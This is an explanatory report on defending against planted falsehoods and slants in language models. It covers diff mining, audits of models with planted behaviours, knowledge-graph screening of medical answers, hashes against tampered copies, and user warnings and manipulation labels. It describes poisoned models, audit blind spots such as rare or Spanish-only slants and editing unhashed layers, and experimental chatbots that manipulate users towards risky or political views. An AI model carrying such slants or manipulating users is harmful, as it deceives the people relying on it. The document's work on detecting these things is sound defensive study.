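One way to look for a slant is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does. The method runs both versions on the same text and lists the words that the fine-tuned model scores unusually high.

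The researchers applied the method to a model that had learned false beliefs about reward models, which are systems that grade a model's answers during training. One false belief was that reward models give higher grades to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and the word "chocolate" appeared in the list. Another was that they give higher grades to Spanish answers that contain a colour word, and colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor who tests only in English could therefore miss a slant aimed at Spanish speakers. The method also needs the model from before the change, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

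*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. The researchers started with 13 models and kept only those that showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers to relevant prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would catch a slant that appears in one answer in ten, which an attacker might well prefer.

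Another approach is to have an AI auditor question the suspect model. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditor had to identify a planted liking for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. A vague finding, such as that the model seemed to like animals, counted as a failure. The auditing tool's standard scoring covered 38 kinds of behaviour but gave no credit for finding a harmless-looking preference, so the researchers had to replace it. They also told the auditor that the model had a hidden preference, whereas a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find.

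### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

An operator can also check each answer before the user sees it, without knowing how a falsehood got into the model. Alber and colleagues built such a system for medicine. It compares answers with a knowledge graph, a database of facts each stored as two concepts and the relation between them. Their graph, called BIOS, came from an automated search of medical papers. Removing synonyms left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

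The screening works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from the answer and writes each one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
2. A second model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" also matches "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The system looks for the resulting fact in the graph. If the fact isn't there, the claim counts as false.
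4. If the claim contains a negation, the system reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph contains no fact saying that aspirin treats it.
5. The system marks an answer with unverified claims as possible misinformation.

Step 4 can let false claims through when the graph is incomplete. For example, if the graph lacks the fact that a rare drug treats a certain disease, the system accepts the false claim that the drug does not treat it.

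The test used 1,000 passages, according to Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025). The system caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It also wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless passages, based on a calculation from the published precision, catch rate and accuracy. Most of its alarms were still correct because, by the same calculation, about 71% of the test passages were harmful.

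In normal use, most answers would be harmless. If 50 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the system would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 540 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, quotes the team's leader as saying that the framework "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs". It could do so only if someone had time to review all those alarms or users accepted losing more than half of the harmless answers.

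The choice of graph also shows why a catch rate means little on its own. When Alber and colleagues used a different graph, with only about 11% of the true relations, the catch rate rose to 94.5%, but by the same calculation the system flagged about 92% of the harmless passages. Better extraction of claims may help more, since the results for manual extraction imply that the system flagged only about 22% of harmless passages, though on a different mix of passages.

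The team also tried three other measures on poisoned models: adding an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplying relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful content. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two measures might work better in a finished chatbot.

Knowledge-graph screening suits medicine because many medical facts are stable and researchers have already collected them in databases. But attackers may be able to corrupt the source of those facts. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated this risk for graphs built from the medical literature.

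In politics, people often ask about recent events that no graph contains yet, so the system would flag true and false reports alike. It would also miss a slant that comes only from emphasis, as in Fisher and colleagues' chatbots. It would work poorly for stereotypes too, because a database can't be used to determine which of two pupils in a story is bad at maths.

### Proving where a model came from

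Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. The original developer publishes the model's hash, and anyone who downloads a copy can calculate its hash and compare the two. This would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who compared its weights with EleutherAI's.

A digital signature adds proof of who published the hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and others verify the signature with a matching public key. The downloader still has to check that the name is right, because an impostor can sign its own model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI" and the signature will be valid.

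A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer published it. It doesn't show that the training data were free of planted falsehoods, that the developer is honest or that the model's answers are true. A different hash doesn't prove tampering, because compressing or fine-tuning a model also changes the hash. Many people use compressed copies, so they would need a signed record from whoever made the copy, and a reason to trust them.

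The hash also has to cover everything that affects the answers. Han and colleagues mention hashing only a subset of the weights, but an attacker who knew which weights were hashed could edit a different layer. Even a hash of all the weights would miss the method Fogel and colleagues demonstrated, which changes other parts of the model file.

Han and colleagues also propose keeping a permanent record of every update and accepting a new version only after automated medical tests and approval by clinicians. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these ideas extensively in practice. Their perplexity results suggest that the automated tests would catch a planted fact only if they included that fact.

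Users of an online chatbot can't hash its weights, because the model runs on the company's computers. They may be able to read its system prompt if the company publishes it, as xAI promised to do for Grok. A dated history of the prompt lets outsiders see when an instruction changed and object to a slanted one. But even if the published prompt is neutral and is the one the service uses, the chatbot's answers may still be false.

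### Warning users before a conversation

Some measures are meant to make people less likely to accept a misleading answer. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then talked to a model trying to change their political views.

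In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the model's influence by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no clear difference.

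Orchinik and Rand combined the results and concluded that warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The benefit looks smaller when measured in points. Warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, while people who got no warning moved by an average of 8.4, which would make the reduction about a quarter. That ratio is only rough because the averages weight the two experiments and their topics differently.

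General trust in generative AI fell 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the warned groups than in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people trusted accurate answers as much as before, because every participant talked to a model set up to persuade them. To test that, researchers would have to give the same warning to people using an honest chatbot. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study found it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a warning might make people doubt both.

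The experiments were also about political opinions, and Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues often accepted false answers despite a warning that the adviser might be wrong. A permanent notice above a chat window may have less effect than a warning in an experiment, because people get used to it and stop reading it.

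### Labelling manipulation during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate interface with 488 Americans. Participants chose a topic, such as managing money, and asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages.

About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden motive it might serve.

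People without the labels moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot promoted. Those with the labels moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and found its advice more biased. Their intention to follow the advice fell too, but by less than their trust.

The labels were better than any real product could currently provide. The chatbot chose a tactic when planning each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's agreement with them was hardly better than chance, at most 0.11.

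The experiment also can't show which part of the interface helped. The opening notice may have produced much of the benefit, as the warning did in Orchinik and Rand's study. The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot either, so the interface's effect on trust in good advice is again unknown. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end, after everyone had learned about the manipulation. On one of the four questions, whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind, it fell further among people who had seen the labels.

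Even with the labels, people seldom questioned the evidence. In the labelled conversations, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, and only 21 of 1,927 asked for sources or proof. People disputed the advice about six times as often as they challenged the chatbot's motives.

These labels would probably do little against a typical planted falsehood. A chatbot can give the wrong closing time for a polling station without using flattery or pressure, so the interface would have no tactic to label. The labels are better suited to a chatbot that pushes a product or a political view over several messages.

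### Which measure helps at which step

| Measure | Step it acts on | Who has to carry it out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering web archives | Planting | The developer | Can't stop someone changing the finished model |
| Publishing the system prompt | Planting | The operator, with outsiders reading it | The service may use a different prompt |
| Hashes and signatures | Distribution | The developer publishes them and the downloader checks | A genuine model can still give false answers |
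| Detecting edits or slants | Distribution | The downloader, the repository or an auditor | Often needs the right question or the original model |
| Questions on high-risk topics | False answer | The operator or outside testers | Misses topics that nobody thought of |
| Training models to decline to mislead | False answer | The developer | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Knowledge-graph screening | False answer | The operator | Many false alarms, and only for settled facts |
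| A warning before the conversation | Acceptance | The operator, a school or an employer | Doesn't show which answer is false |
| Labels on manipulative replies | Acceptance | The operator or a separate interface | A plain falsehood has no tactic to label |
| Correction after the conversation | Acceptance and onward spread | Someone who knows what the user read | Usually nobody does |

The right protection depends on the attacker. If someone uploads an altered copy of a model, the developer's easiest protection is to download the model from its original publisher and compare the hashes, which takes minutes and doesn't require guessing the falsehood. This doesn't help against web seeding, where the false page is on the internet and the model may be genuine. The operator then has to control which sources the chatbot uses or check what it says.

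Many of these measures rely on the operator, which is a problem if the operator did the tampering. A company that deliberately slants its chatbot won't screen out the slant or warn users about it. Outside testers can still question the service, but without the weights they can't use most of the methods for finding edits. Individual users can do even less, but they can confirm a dose with a pharmacist or polling hours on the election office's website. Such checks work for both tampering and ordinary mistakes, as long as the user thinks to do them.
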